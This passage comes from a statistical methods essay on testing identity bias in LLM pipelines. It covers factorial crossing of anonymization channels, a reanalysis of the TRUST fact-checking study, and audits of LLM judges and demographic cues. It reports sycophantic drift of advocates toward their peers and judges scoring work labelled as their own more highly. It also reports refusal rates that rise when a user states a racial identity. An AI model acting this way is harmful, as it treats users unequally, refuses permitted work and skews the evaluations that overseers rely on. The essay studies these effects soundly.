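The original coefficient is a visible-minus-hidden difference, so its counterpart in TRUST is the difference between two arms. The raw score, which Dietrich also calls IBC, corresponds to the gap in a single condition. Qwen-32B's coefficient of 0.584 cannot be compared directly with GPT-5.2's raw score of 0.644, because the first measures bias as a difference between rates, while the second measures total movement in points on the −2 to +2 scale.

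The two experiments also hide different information. The debate experiment removed labels that told an agent which answer was its own. TRUST's hidden arms remove model names, but each advocate still knows which scores are its own and which are its peers'. The cue behind the large effects in debate is therefore present in every arm of the TRUST study. Choi and colleagues also found smaller coefficients when agents had different personas (0.390 instead of 0.584 for Qwen-32B) and when four peers disagreed with an agent instead of one. TRUST's advocates have distinct roles and two peers each. For these reasons, a small effect of peer names in TRUST would not be surprising.

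### The results, cell by cell

Dietrich ran one test that hid names only in the second-round material and another that hid them in the fact-checker's report as well. With the fact-checker's setting as the first digit and the peer context's as the second, these are the average raw scores:

| Family | y11 | y10 | y11 − y10 | y11, run again | y00 | y11 − y00 | Reported effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
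| Claude | 0.220 | 0.230 | −0.009 | 0.239 | 0.208 | +0.030 | +0.040 |
| Gemini | 0.407 | 0.425 | −0.018 | 0.469 | 0.432 | +0.037 | +0.055 |
| GPT | 0.644 | 0.641 | +0.003 | 0.653 | 0.566 | +0.087 | +0.084 |
| Mixed | 0.354 | 0.351 | +0.003 | 0.391 | 0.422 | −0.031 | −0.034 |

(A few differences are off by 0.001 because of rounding.) GPT's +0.087 amounts to about one extra one-point move towards the peers in every eleven or twelve signals.

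The first test is a one-channel test of B, and it gives the effect of the peers' names while the fact-checker's name is visible. The other is an all-hidden test. Dietrich obtains the effect of the fact-checker's name by subtracting one result from the other:

(y11 − y00) − (y11 − y10) = y10 − y00

This is the simple effect of A with B hidden. The effect in production is y11 − y01, but the study has no arm for y01, the cell in which advocates see their peers' names but not the fact-checker's. Without it, nobody can compute the interaction, the main effects or the production effect of the fact-checker's name. Dietrich accurately describes the experiment as crossing four model families with two scopes of anonymization, but that design does not cross the channels with each other.

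Hiding the names in y10 and y00 also leaves the advocates' writing style visible. In Dietrich's later study of writing style, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose among four model families and correctly identified 97% of Gemini's texts and 62% of GPT's. Claude reads the reasoning of both these models when it serves as the charitable advocate in the Mixed family. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) also reports that, during testing, Gemini models sometimes described themselves as trained by Google.

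Dietrich recommends mixed ensembles, partly for their "lower baseline sycophancy". The table supports this only in part, because the Mixed family moved towards its peers less than Gemini and GPT did but more than Claude, which had the lowest raw score in every arm. The other argument for mixed ensembles is that they reached consensus in 61% of second rounds, against 45% for Claude and GPT and 30% for Gemini. The two arguments are in tension, since advocates usually reach consensus by moving towards one another, which the raw score counts as sycophancy.

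### Did the channels cancel?

According to Dietrich, the one-channel test came out near zero because the fact-checker's name and the peers' names have opposite effects. As the previous section showed, the fact-checker's name could have offset the peers' names only if the two channels interact, because it was visible in both arms of the test.

The effect sizes do not fit cancellation either. Opposite additive effects would show up in one-channel tests and cancel in the all-hidden test. The TRUST results show the reverse, with near-zero effects in the one-channel test and larger ones in the all-hidden test. Claude's reported effects are −0.009 for the peers' names and +0.040 for the fact-checker's, so the first is too small to cancel much of the second. GPT's effects are both positive, so they would not cancel.

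The figures look more like those of a pipeline in which B does little and A does something. In such a pipeline, a one-channel test of B correctly gives about zero, the all-hidden test picks up the effect of A, and neither channel masks the other. The results therefore don't show that one-channel tests fail in TRUST, because the study tested only one of the two channels on its own. A similar test of the fact-checker's name might have found its effect.

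Dietrich gives another reason for the near-zero results: the advocates' roles suppress the effect of peer names. A critical advocate that moves towards a charitable peer's position departs from its role, so the role discourages it from shifting, whoever the peer is. If so, B has little effect in this pipeline, which would explain a near-zero result without cancellation.

There is some evidence against it, however. In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich had Mistral Large read 450 reasoning texts from visible runs of the Mixed family and judge which role each text reflected. The critical advocate kept to its role in 80% of its texts and the balanced one in 89%, but the charitable one in only 10%. Mistral Large judged 69 of the charitable advocate's 150 texts critical and 66 balanced. Dietrich attributes this to a standing instruction that fact-checks take precedence over what the model learned in training.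 A role that an advocate rarely plays can't do much to keep its position from shifting. The raw scores also raise doubt, because advocates in every family moved towards their peers, and it isn't obvious why a role would block the influence of a peer's name but not that of the peer's arguments.

The proposed mechanism for the fact-checker channel also fits the design poorly. Dietrich suggests that when all the advocates are the same model, the fact-checker's name completes a shared identity and makes them more responsive to one another, whereas the Mixed family has no shared identity to complete. But the fact-checker was always Gemini, so its name matched the advocates' model in the Gemini family, the critical advocate's model in the Mixed family, and no advocate's model in the other two. The largest reported effect is in the GPT family, where there was no match. In addition, the reported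 effect of A compares y10 with y00, and the peers' names are hidden in both, so advocates in those cells could not learn from names that they shared a model, although they may have recognised one another's style.

Dietrich discloses the overlap between the fact-checker and the critical advocate, and checks for signs that it distorted the results. If the critical advocate placed extra trust in reports from its own model, its Logos scores might differ in the families where the models match. Its raw Logos score was 0.000 in the Gemini family and 0.100 in the Mixed family, where the models match, and 0.021 in the Claude family, where they differ. Those gaps are small compared with the standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.30. As Dietrich says, the check cannot rule out the confound, and a proper test would need a fact-checker that is not also an advocate.

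Cancellation could still have happened, since an interaction could have hidden a real effect of the peers' names. The published arms contain no evidence of this, yet by June, Dietrich's study of writing style was citing sign cancellation as a finding that the earlier work had confirmed.

### How much of the pattern is noise?

The study contains an accidental check on its own precision. Dietrich ran the visible arm twice with the same settings, once for each test. Any difference between the two results comes from chance or from some change between the two batches of runs, such as a provider updating its model.

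| Family | Change in y11 between batches | Reported effect of A | y10 − y00, subtracted directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | +0.019 | +0.040 | +0.022 |
| Gemini | +0.062 | +0.055 | −0.007 |
| GPT | +0.009 | +0.084 | +0.075 |
| Mixed | +0.037 | −0.034 | −0.071 |

For Gemini and Mixed, two arms with identical settings differ by more than the reported effect of the fact-checker's name.

The last column takes the shortest route to y10 − y00, which is to subtract one hidden arm from the other. Its results differ from the reported ones because the visible arms do not cancel exactly when they come from separate batches. Write y11′ for the visible arm of the one-channel test and y11″ for that of the all-hidden test. Then

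reported effect = (y11″ − y00) − (y11′ − y10) = (y10 − y00) + (y11″ − y11′)

The reported effect is the direct subtraction plus the change between batches. For Gemini this is −0.007 + 0.062 = +0.055, so the entire positive effect comes from the difference between two runs of the same arm. Direct subtraction therefore removes the pattern in which every single-model family has a positive effect and the Mixed family has a negative one, although Gemini's −0.007 is too close to zero to be evidence of a negative effect.

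There is still a good argument for Dietrich's method. If something raised every score in the later batch, a direct subtraction would include that drift in the estimated effect of the name, while comparing each hidden arm with a visible arm from its own batch would remove it. The data give some reason to suspect drift. All four visible arms scored higher in the all-hidden test, and chance alone would move all four in the same direction one time in eight. In the one-channel test, the visible and hidden arms also differ by no more than 0.018 in every family, which is less than the difference in three of the four pairs of identical arms from different batches. We would expect this if arms in the same batch shared a drift.

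If there was no drift, the longer subtraction only adds noise. It combines four arms instead of two, which doubles the variance and raises the standard error by about 41%. The better method depends on whether drift or chance was larger, which is hard to tell from four pairs of arms.

Under either method the effects are small compared with the noise. Dietrich reports that none of the differences reaches two standard errors and calls them directional estimates. A rough calculation from the repeated arms supports this. The root mean square of the four changes is 0.038. If all four are due to chance, this estimates the standard error of a difference between two arms. The reported effects use four arms, so their standard error is about 0.053. GPT's +0.084 is then 1.6 standard errors from zero, and the other three are about one or less. GPT's all-hidden result is 2.3 standard errors from zero,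 below the usual 5% threshold, which is about 2.8 with only four repeats to estimate the noise from. It was also the largest of four results. If model names have an effect in TRUST, the GPT family seems the best place to look for it.

Dietrich also writes that the results establish the sign of the channel effects. This claim is too strong because most of the standard errors are as large as the effects. It is weakest for Gemini, where the sign depends on which subtraction is used.

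### What the missing arm would decide

Suppose the noise were small enough to ignore. The three cells of the TRUST study would still be compatible with very different pipelines. Take GPT and put its cells on one scale by starting from the visible arm of the all-hidden test, y11 = 0.653. Then y00 = 0.566, and y10 = 0.653 − 0.003 = 0.650. The fourth cell, y01, could have any of these invented values:

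| What the channels do | y01 | Effect of A with B visible | Effect of B with A hidden | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add, and peer names hardly matter | 0.569 | +0.084 | +0.003 | 0 |
| Any visible model name is enough | 0.653 | 0 | +0.087 | −0.084 |
| Peer names reduce movement unless the fact-checker's name is also visible | 0.466 | +0.187 | −0.100 | +0.103 |

All three rows reproduce the published GPT differences exactly. In the first row, the one-channel test of B was right and nothing was masked. In the second, the channels are redundant. The third is closest to Dietrich's account, because the peers' names have a substantial effect of the opposite sign. Even there, the one-channel test misses it only because of the +0.103 interaction.

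The right repair also depends on which row is true. If the first is, deleting the fact-checker's name from its report removes nearly all of the bias. If any visible name is enough to cause the bias, deleting the fact-checker's name has no effect unless the peers' names are deleted too. In the last case, deleting only the fact-checker's name would lower the raw score by 0.187, more than twice as much as deleting both, but peer names would still push advocates apart. The design has the same gap for the Mixed family, which TRUST uses, so nobody knows what deleting only the fact-checker's name would do there.

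The study could have included the missing arm, y01, without adding runs. Each family went through four arms: y11, y10, y11 again and y00. Replacing the second y11 arm with y01 would have fully crossed the design and kept the total at 2,400 runs. It would also have removed the repeat that shows how noisy the scores are, and 150 runs in the new cell would barely have been enough to distinguish the first two rows of the table, which differ by 0.084. However, if all four cells had run in one batch, in mixed order, any drift would have affected them equally, and there would have been no need to choose between the two subtractions.

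## Listing the channels and deciding how to switch each one

In TRUST, both channels were names that code inserted into prompts, and the code could insert either one without the other. Most pipelines have no list of the places where identity enters, and some identity signals are part of the work itself. If a tester leaves a channel off the list, it stays open in every cell, including the one meant to hide all identity signals.

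### Tracing the prompts

The list should come from logs rather than prompt templates. A template shows where a programmer meant a name to go, but the finished prompt may also contain stored facts about the user and text from models earlier in the chain. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) mentions that system prompts, agent names and message headers can accidentally reveal a model's identity to other models.

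The tester can save the complete text sent to each model for a dozen or so ordinary requests, then search it for the names of models, companies and users, and for phrases such as "your previous answer". Someone should also read a few of the saved texts in full, because a search finds only what the tester thought to look for.

For each signal, the tester then notes which model reads it, how to switch it, and what else changes at the same time. For the invented pipeline in which one model drafts answers and a judge scores them, the list might look like this:

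| Signal | Read by | How to switch it | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting model's name in a metadata field | Judge | Delete or replace the name | Almost nothing |
| The same name in a signature line | Judge | Delete or replace the line | Length of the draft, slightly |
| User's stored profile | Drafting model and judge | Leave it out of either prompt or both | The draft, if the drafting model reads the profile |
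| User's dialect | Drafting model and judge | Rewrite the question | Wording, and perhaps clarity |
| Drafting model's writing style | Judge | Have a third model rewrite every draft | Wording, and perhaps quality |

Two signals can be separate channels only if every combination of their settings is possible. The metadata field and the signature line probably use the same variable, so they switch on and off together unless the tester adds a second switch. If one never appears without the other in production, the tester can treat them as a single channel and halve the number of cells. They need separate switches if one is sometimes missing.

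The stored profile counts as two channels because it reaches the judge both directly and through the draft. A drafting model given the user's nationality may mention it or use different examples, and those changes stay in the draft even if the profile is deleted from the judge's prompt. To separate the two channels, the tester can produce one draft with the profile and one without, then show each draft to the judge with and without the profile. Using the same draft with and without the profile in the judge's prompt measures only the judge's direct response to the profile. That matches the definition of identity bias, which holds content fixed, but it misses the harm to a user who gets a worse draft because of the profile.

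In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger and Veit (2026) audit LLMs for this kind of leakage. They have several LLMs turn anonymous profiles from a German job-matching platform into résumés, changing only the applicant's name, which suggests a gender and an ethnicity. They then anonymise the résumés and test whether those attributes can still be recovered. The original profiles contain no names, ages, genders or ethnicities, so any demographic signal left in a résumé must come from the name given to the LLM that wrote it.

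### Checking that hidden identities stay hidden

Deleting a label closes a channel only if the same information does not appear elsewhere. Earlier audits of anonymised résumés had attributed the remaining leakage to applicants' listed languages. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) made the language fields identical in 620 résumés and varied only cues in the prose. Nine open-weight models still recovered the intended ethnocultural group at an average rate of 0.757. The rate was 1.000 with the strongest cues. With the faintest, it ranged from 0.086 to 0.690 depending on the model, so a tester has to check every model in the pipeline.

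A leak changes which cell the tester is running. If the label is gone but the style still reveals the author, the supposed y00 cell actually has one channel open. When the label and the style are redundant, an all-hidden test with this leak fails in the same way as a one-channel test. The judge knows the author in both cells, so the test shows no difference.

Testers can look for such a leak by training a classifier, as Dietrich did with political analyses, or by asking the pipeline's own models to name the source. Del Giudice and colleagues used a third method that needs neither training nor questions. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and text in a familiar style tends to get a higher one. They compared the probability each model assigned to messages from its own family with the probability it assigned to messages from other families. The gap was small, at most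 0.07 nats per character (a nat is a unit of log-probability), but it was present even when the models were given no labels.

A recoverable identity may still have little effect on the output. When Chen and Xiao had models score the résumés, the differences between groups were very small. Conversely, wording can apparently change a model's answers without any measurable guess about race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked their models to infer each user's race from the prompt, OLMo2-7B never inferred that a user was Black from African American Vernacular English (AAVE), yet it had the largest dialect disparities of the three models, with outcome ratios between 0.92 and 1.08.

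A leakage check can show that a cell fails to hide identity, but not how much the leak affects the pipeline's output. To measure that effect, the tester has to vary the leaking channel itself, either by rewriting the text or by attaching false labels to it.

### True, false, neutral or no label

"Visible" can mean showing a true label or a false one, and "hidden" can mean deleting the label or replacing it with a neutral placeholder.

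Deletion removes the identity and also some text, and the text can have an effect of its own. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave models unfinished sentences about gender, race, religion and politics and asked for a one-sentence completion. In some prompts the user first introduced himself by race or nationality, sex and job. In others the instruction was in AAVE or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The control prompt had no introduction and used standard English. For Gemma-3-12B, with 2,201 sentences in each condition, the refusal rates were:

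| Prompt | Refusals | Difference from control, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.5% | |
| User says he is White | 20.7% | +16 |
| User says he is Black | 28.9% | +24 |
| User says he is Singaporean | 18.8% | +14 |
| Instruction in AAVE | 5.4% | +1 |
| Instruction in Singlish | 0.8% | −4 |

(Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright policy refusals. In the rest, the model typically asked for more context or for the full prompt, which Haq and Saldías counted as a failure to do the task.)

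Introducing the user as White raised refusals by 16 points, so much of the 24-point effect for the Black user may come from something all the introductions share, such as the mention of a job or the request for help. The Black introduction adds about 8 points compared with the White one. The 24-point figure estimates the effect of adding such introductions to a product's prompts, while the 8-point figure measures the difference between two users who have them. The sign of an effect can also depend on the reference, as the Singaporean user's introduction raises refusals by 14 points compared with the control but lowers them by about 2 compared with the White introduction.

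A placeholder can separate the effect of an identity from the effect of the text that carries it. Here, the placeholder would be an introduction that gives the job and asks for help but leaves out race and nationality. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) tests for stereotypes using indirect cues, such as wrinkles to suggest age, and includes two controls. One uses a placeholder, replacing the cue with a statement that implies nothing about identity, such as that the person has a blue pen. The other leaves the statement out. Comparing the two controls shows the effect of an extra statement by itself.

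They also checked whether their cues worked, keeping only the 60 of 140 candidates on which human annotators substantially agreed. None of the cues for race passed, so they dropped race from the benchmark.

Some placeholders that seem neutral can affect a judge's scores. Chae, Kim and colleagues, whose experiment is described below, cite a 2025 study by Marioriyad and colleagues in which judges preferred work attributed to an expert, a human or an LLM over work whose origin was labelled "unknown". Replacing a name with "unknown" could therefore lower a score even if the judge isn't biased for or against the name.

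Placeholders can also preserve the grouping that the names conveyed. Del Giudice and colleagues put between nine and 25 agents from several model families into games in which the group had to elect a leader or agree on members to exclude. Nothing in the games rewarded an agent for siding with its own family. The researchers then looked for clusters of agents that adopted one another's votes, and measured how well the clusters matched the labels. Their measure is near 0 when clusters and labels are unrelated and 1 when they coincide. For nine agents in three equal families, the averages were:

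| What the agents saw | Electing a leader | Excluding members |
|---|---|---|
| No labels (compared with true families) | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True family names | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| One colour per family | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Shuffled colours | 0.28 | 0.95 |

The colours don't indicate which company made a model, but the agents still divided along them, and in the exclusion game they did so even more than along family names. A tester who replaced each family's name with a colour would hide the names but still show which agents belong to the same group. A safer placeholder is either identical for every agent or different for every agent. The same condition applies to the placeholder that replaced model names in TRUST's hidden arms.

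False labels separate the effect of an agent's label from the effect of its writing style. With true labels, both always indicate the same family, so no analysis can tell which one the other agents follow, which is a form of aliasing. When the labels were shuffled in the leader election, the clusters matched the shuffled family names at 0.35 but the true families at only 0.10, so the labels had much more influence than anything the agents could recognise in one another's messages.

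Shuffling the labels can leave part of the true grouping intact. Del Giudice and colleagues gave every agent a false label and kept the number of each label unchanged. With families of four, three and two, these rules force all the members of one family to share the same false label, which keeps that family grouped together. In those runs, the clusters also matched the true families well enough to pass the researchers' test. Assigning labels at random, and letting some be true by chance, would avoid this forced overlap.

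### When showing a label averages to nothing

A test that compares "label shown" with "label hidden" treats all labels as one setting. If some labels raise a score and others lower it, the average effect can be close to zero. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest example in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, where they also tested every combination of two identity signals.

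One experiment removed writing style as a channel by having models choose text instead of writing it. Each of ten LLMs picked 20 items from a pool of 200 one-sentence story elements and repeated the task 30 times. All the wording came from the pool, but a simple classifier still identified the right model for 50.7% of the selections, compared with 10% by chance.

The same ten models then acted as judges and scored the selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, such as originality and coherence. They first scored everything without labels. For each judge, Chae and colleagues then formed 40 pairs, each matching one of the judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had scored about equally. The judge scored every selection three times under each of two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", for a total of 4,800 runs across the ten judges. Neither label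 named a model, so a model's reputation couldn't affect the result.

| Average score | Label says "own" | Label says "other" |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge's own selection** | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| **Another model's selection** | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label added 0.42 points to the judge's own selections and 0.43 to those of other models. The interaction is 4.92 − 4.50 − 4.91 + 4.48 = −0.01, so the effects of label and source were additive in this experiment. A tester who varied the label on only one kind of selection would have found about the same effect, but could not have known that without running all four cells.

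The tiny effect of the real source is weaker evidence, because the researchers had matched the pairs on the judges' blind scores, which removes most of the difference between sources in advance. Matching does not force the interaction to be zero, since the "own" label could still have affected a judge's scores more when the selection looked like one of the judge's own. For originality, the 95% interval for the interaction runs from −0.14 to +0.05, compared with a label effect of 0.53, so a modest interaction remains possible. Judges might also behave differently when reading ordinary prose, which contains much stronger clues to authorship.

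The blind scores show which way each label pushed. The last column below is the average of the two shifts, which is what a test of "label shown" against "label hidden" would report if half the labels said "own":

| Judge | Shift with "own" label | Shift with "other" label | Difference between labels | Any label minus no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 | −0.02 |
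| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 | +0.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 | −0.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 | −0.29 |
| Average of all ten | +0.15 | −0.28 | 0.43 | −0.07 |

Gemini has one of the largest label effects in the study, but its result in the last column is almost zero. Six of the ten judges raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek reliably showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 only the decrease.

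The average also depends on the mix of labels. If a share p of the labels are "own" and the rest are "other", the average shift for all ten judges is 0.15p − 0.28(1 − p), which is zero when p is about 0.65. In a panel where each of ten models scores everyone's work equally often, p is 0.1 and the average shift is about −0.24. The effects of the two labels can cancel, as those of technical and personal questions did, so the tester has to give the label three levels (own, other and none) and report each one.

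The researchers had to collect the blind scores first because they used them to form the pairs. If a judge became harsher between the two experiments, both of its shifts would move down, which might explain why Llama 4 Maverick marked selections down under either label. This would not affect the difference between labels, which comes from runs in the same experiment. Running the blind cell again alongside the labelled ones would have protected the directions of the shifts too.

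Effects can also cancel across criteria. Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On ten-point scales, the "own" label raised novelty scores by 0.24 and excitement scores by 0.21, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. A total across the criteria would have understated how much the label changed the scores.

Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, used real model names, which is closer to how many pipelines work. Seven judges scored answers from three models, first without the author's name and then with it. On the 29 questions about politics and preferences, naming the author raised the average score in ten of the 18 judge–author pairs and lowered it in eight. The changes ranged from +2.93 to −2.15 points, and the average over the pairs was only +0.45. (Their formula defines the change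 with the opposite sign from their discussion, but the signs are mixed either way.)

That looks like cancellation, though noise could produce similar results. Only two of the 18 pairs were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one, and neither would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 18 tests. The study is a good reason to report results by pair, but it is weak evidence that any particular judge favours any particular author.

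### Cues that disagree about the same identity

Channels that carry the same identity can also have opposite effects. Tonneau and colleagues looked for this in nine combinations of task and model. In eight, at least two cues for race gave group differences in opposite directions, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. The count for gender was also eight. Individual cues disagreed with the direction that most cues supported in each combination in 32.4% of comparisons for race and 22.6% for gender.

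These percentages don't measure how often a single cue gives a wrong answer, because the result most cues agree on isn't necessarily correct. Some group differences are so close to zero that their direction hardly matters. The eight reversals are stronger evidence because they require clear differences in both directions.

The choice of levels may explain part of the disagreement. Dialect differed from the majority most often, in six of the nine combinations for race. But the dialect test compared AAVE with standard English, while the other tests compared a cue for a Black user with a matching cue for a White user. Tonneau and colleagues chose standard English because a matched "White dialect" would also have signaled region or class.

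Cues also differ in strength. GPT-5.2 inferred that the user was Black 99.3% of the time when a stored description said so, 8.6% to 35.6% of the time from first names, depending on the list of names, and less than 2% of the time from an earlier conversation. So for many prompts, a cell with a "visible" name may be closer to hidden than to visible. Tonneau and colleagues recommend measuring how strongly each cue signals the group, and what else it changes, before drawing conclusions about bias. They also recommend reporting each cue separately instead of pooling them.

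Compared with the control, both cues for a Black user raised refusals. The refusal rate was 4.5% for the control, 5.4% for AAVE, and 28.9% when the user's introduction stated a Black identity. Haq and Saldías say that stating a Black identity raises refusals and writing in dialect lowers them, but AAVE lowers refusals only when compared with the stated identity. The cues for a Singaporean user do have opposite effects, since the introduction raised refusals by 14 points and Singlish lowered them by 4.

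Another of their measures changes direction between the two cues for both groups. They used a classifier to estimate how negatively each completion portrayed its subject, on a scale from 0 to 1, relative to the original Wikipedia text. Completions for the self-described Black user were 0.005 less negative than those for the self-described White user, while completions for AAVE were 0.006 more negative than those for standard English. For the Singaporean user, the figures were 0.008 less negative and 0.016 more negative. These differences are too small for a reader to notice in a single answer, but two audits that each used only one of the cues would have reported effects in opposite directions.

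### Cues that occur together

In both of these studies, each prompt contained one kind of cue. Young and Matthews (2026) also used one kind of cue per prompt in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They gave models descriptions of patients in acute pain and varied the patients' race and sex. One condition stated the patient's identity and another conveyed it only through a name. In their first study, which used four open-weight models, no difference between patients remained significant after correction for multiple tests. They gave each group two names because, with only one, an auditor can't separate the effect of the group from the associations of that name, which is a known problem in hiring audits. They tested names and stated identities separately, but many real patient records contain both.

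Chae et al. and Del Giudice et al. varied two identity signals at once by attaching true and false labels to work that still carried traces of its source. The three studies of user and patient cues include nothing equivalent, so their results can't show whether one cue weakens, strengthens or reverses the effect of another.

The published refusal rates don't determine how often a model would refuse a user who both introduces themselves as Singaporean and writes in Singlish. The introduction alone raises the rate from 4.5% to 18.8%, and Singlish alone lowers it to 0.8%. If these effects were additive in percentage points, the rate with both would be about 4.5 + 14.3 − 3.7 = 15.1%. It would be 18.8% if the introduction determined the rate whatever the dialect, and 0.8% if Singlish prevented most refusals regardless of the introduction. Haq and Saldías point out that chat assistants store facts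 about users and reuse them in later conversations, so someone who once mentioned being Singaporean and now writes in Singlish is already in this untested condition.

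## Choosing between single tests, partial designs and full crossing

The TRUST study and the study of Singlish both stopped one cell short of a full crossing. With two channels, full crossing costs just one arm more than the two one-channel tests, because only the all-hidden arm is missing. With more channels the difference in cost grows quickly:

| Design | 2 channels | 3 channels | 5 channels | What it can detect | What it can miss |
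|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-channel tests | 3 arms | 4 | 6 | Each channel's effect with all the others visible | Redundant channels |
| One-channel tests and all-hidden arm | 4 | 5 | 7 | Also the joint effect of all channels | With three or more channels, effects that appear only when several channels, but not all, are hidden |
| Half-fraction | 2 | 4 | 16 | 2: joint effect only. 3: main effects mixed with two-channel interactions. 5: main effects and two-channel interactions, if higher ones are negligible | Effects that cancel within a mixture |
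| Quarter-fraction | – | – | 8 | Main effects mixed with two-channel interactions | Effects that cancel within a mixture |
| Full crossing | 4 | 8 | 32 | Any difference between cell averages | Opposite effects in different items |

A half-fraction is a carefully chosen half of the cells. With two channels, the half-fraction made up of y11 and y00 is the all-hidden test.

### Five cells that agree and one that does not

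Suppose a pipeline has three channels: the drafting model's name in a metadata field (A), the same name in a signature line (B) and the user's profile (C). The judge model approves 40% of drafts, with one exception. When its prompt contains a user's profile but no author's name anywhere, it approves 30%. In this invented example, the digits again give the settings of A, B and C in order:

| Cell | Hidden | Approval rate | Which test uses it |
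|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Nothing | 0.40 | All of them |
| 011 | A | 0.40 | One-channel test of A |
| 101 | B | 0.40 | One-channel test of B |
| 110 | C | 0.40 | One-channel test of C |
| 000 | A, B and C | 0.40 | All-hidden test |
| 100 | B and C | 0.40 | None |
| 010 | A and C | 0.40 | None |
| 001 | A and B | 0.30 | None |

All four tests give exactly zero because hiding one copy of the name leaves the other in place, and a missing name doesn't matter when the profile is hidden. With three channels, these tests leave out the cells where two channels are hidden.

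A team could also easily create the missing cell. If it deletes the drafting model's name from both places to stop the judge favouring any author, production moves from 111 to 001 and the approval rate falls by ten percentage points.

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) describes this kind of gap geometrically. Modellers often vary the uncertain inputs of a mathematical model one at a time around a baseline. With three inputs, the possible combinations form a cube with the baseline at its centre. Moving one input to its minimum or maximum reaches the middle of a face, never a corner, where all three inputs are extreme. These points all lie on the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube, but with ten inputs the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the equivalent cube.

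Each identity channel is either visible or hidden, with no midpoint, so every combination of settings is a corner of the design. Production is one corner, and a one-channel test changes a single channel to reach a neighbouring corner. Together with production, the one-channel tests cover four of eight corners with three channels, six of 32 with five, and 11 of 1,024 with ten.

These shares measure coverage, not the chance of missing an effect. If the channels are additive, the results at production and its neighbours determine the results at every other corner, however many there are. Saltelli and colleagues make the same exception for models proven to be linear.

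They also list reasons why modellers keep returning to single changes. One is that a model is more likely to crash or malfunction when many inputs change at once. Similarly, deleting every name from a prompt may leave a phrase such as "the report by" with nothing after it. A tester should read a few prompts from each cell before running it.

### Every run informs every main effect

The standard advice in farm research was once to change one thing at a time. Ronald Fisher, a statistician at the Rothamsted agricultural research station in England, argued instead for asking several questions together in *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926). In a passage quoted by Frank Yates, his successor at Rothamsted, Fisher suggested that Nature responds best to a well-planned questionnaire and "will often refuse to answer" a single question until the experimenter raises another subject. He developed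 the argument further in *The Design of Experiments* (1935).

Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, gives a case from a field of peas. The total yields from six plots of each kind, in pounds, were:

| | No nitrogen | Nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| **No potash** | 317.3 | 365.1 |
| **Potash** | 307.5 | 327.1 |

Nitrogen added 47.8 pounds without potash and 19.6 with it. An experimenter who tested each fertilizer only on land that received the other would have found only the 19.6-pound increase, which is well within the noise. Yates points out that this experimenter would have called the response to nitrogen trivial, "a seriously erroneous judgment". A one-channel test is similar because it leaves every other channel visible. However, the interaction was not statistically significant, so the gap between 47.8 and 19.6 may be due to chance.

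Crossing also makes better use of the runs. Suppose a tester can afford N runs in total, each with independent noise of variance σ². In a full crossing with equal numbers of runs per cell, A is visible in half the runs and hidden in the other half, and each half contains every combination of the other channels equally often. The main effect of A is the difference between the averages of the two halves. Its variance is

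σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

Regrouping the same N runs by B gives an estimate of B's main effect with the same variance, and the same is true for every other channel. Each run therefore helps estimate every channel's main effect.

With k one-channel tests, the N runs have to cover k + 1 arms. If each arm gets an equal share, N/(k + 1), the difference between two arms has variance

2σ²(k + 1)/N

The ratio of the two variances is (k + 1)/2, so the single tests would need 1.5 times as many runs as the full crossing to match its precision with two channels, 2 times as many with three and 3 times as many with five. A tester can narrow the gap by giving extra runs to the production arm, since every comparison uses it. The best split reduces the ratio to (1 + √k)²/4, or about 1.9 for three channels and 2.6 for five.

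Yates illustrates the gain with seven light objects to weigh on a scale that needs a zero correction. Weighing each object alone and taking one reading with the pan empty requires eight weighings. Yates also uses eight, but weighs the objects in groups so that each is on the pan four times. An object's weight is estimated as the average of the four weighings that include it minus the average of the four that don't. Every other object appears in two weighings from each set, so its weight cancels. The estimate has a quarter of the variance it would have if each object were weighed alone, as the formula predicts for k = 7.

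A full crossing of seven objects would take 128 weighings. His eight are enough because weights simply add.

The gain applies to main effects. If the channels interact and the tester wants to know the effect of A in production, only two cells of the crossing measure it directly. With three channels, each of those cells has N/8 runs, so the variance of their difference is 16σ²/N, compared with 8σ²/N for a one-channel test, and the crossing is half as efficient for this purpose. Yates accepted a loss of this kind. In his example, an experimenter tests fertilizers on several crop varieties and finds that the varieties respond differently. The experimenter then knows less precisely how the chosen variety responds, but has avoided relying on results from the wrong one.

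Interactions are also hard to measure, an objection the statistician Jerzy Neyman raised in the published discussion of Yates's paper. According to Senn's *The rule of three* (2022), Yates responded by adding the factor ½ to his definition of an interaction, which reduced its standard error. Senn does not regard this as an answer, and he is right, because halving both an estimate and its standard error leaves their ratio unchanged. An experiment large enough to measure main effects may still be too small to show whether the channels interact.

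### How a half-fraction mixes effects

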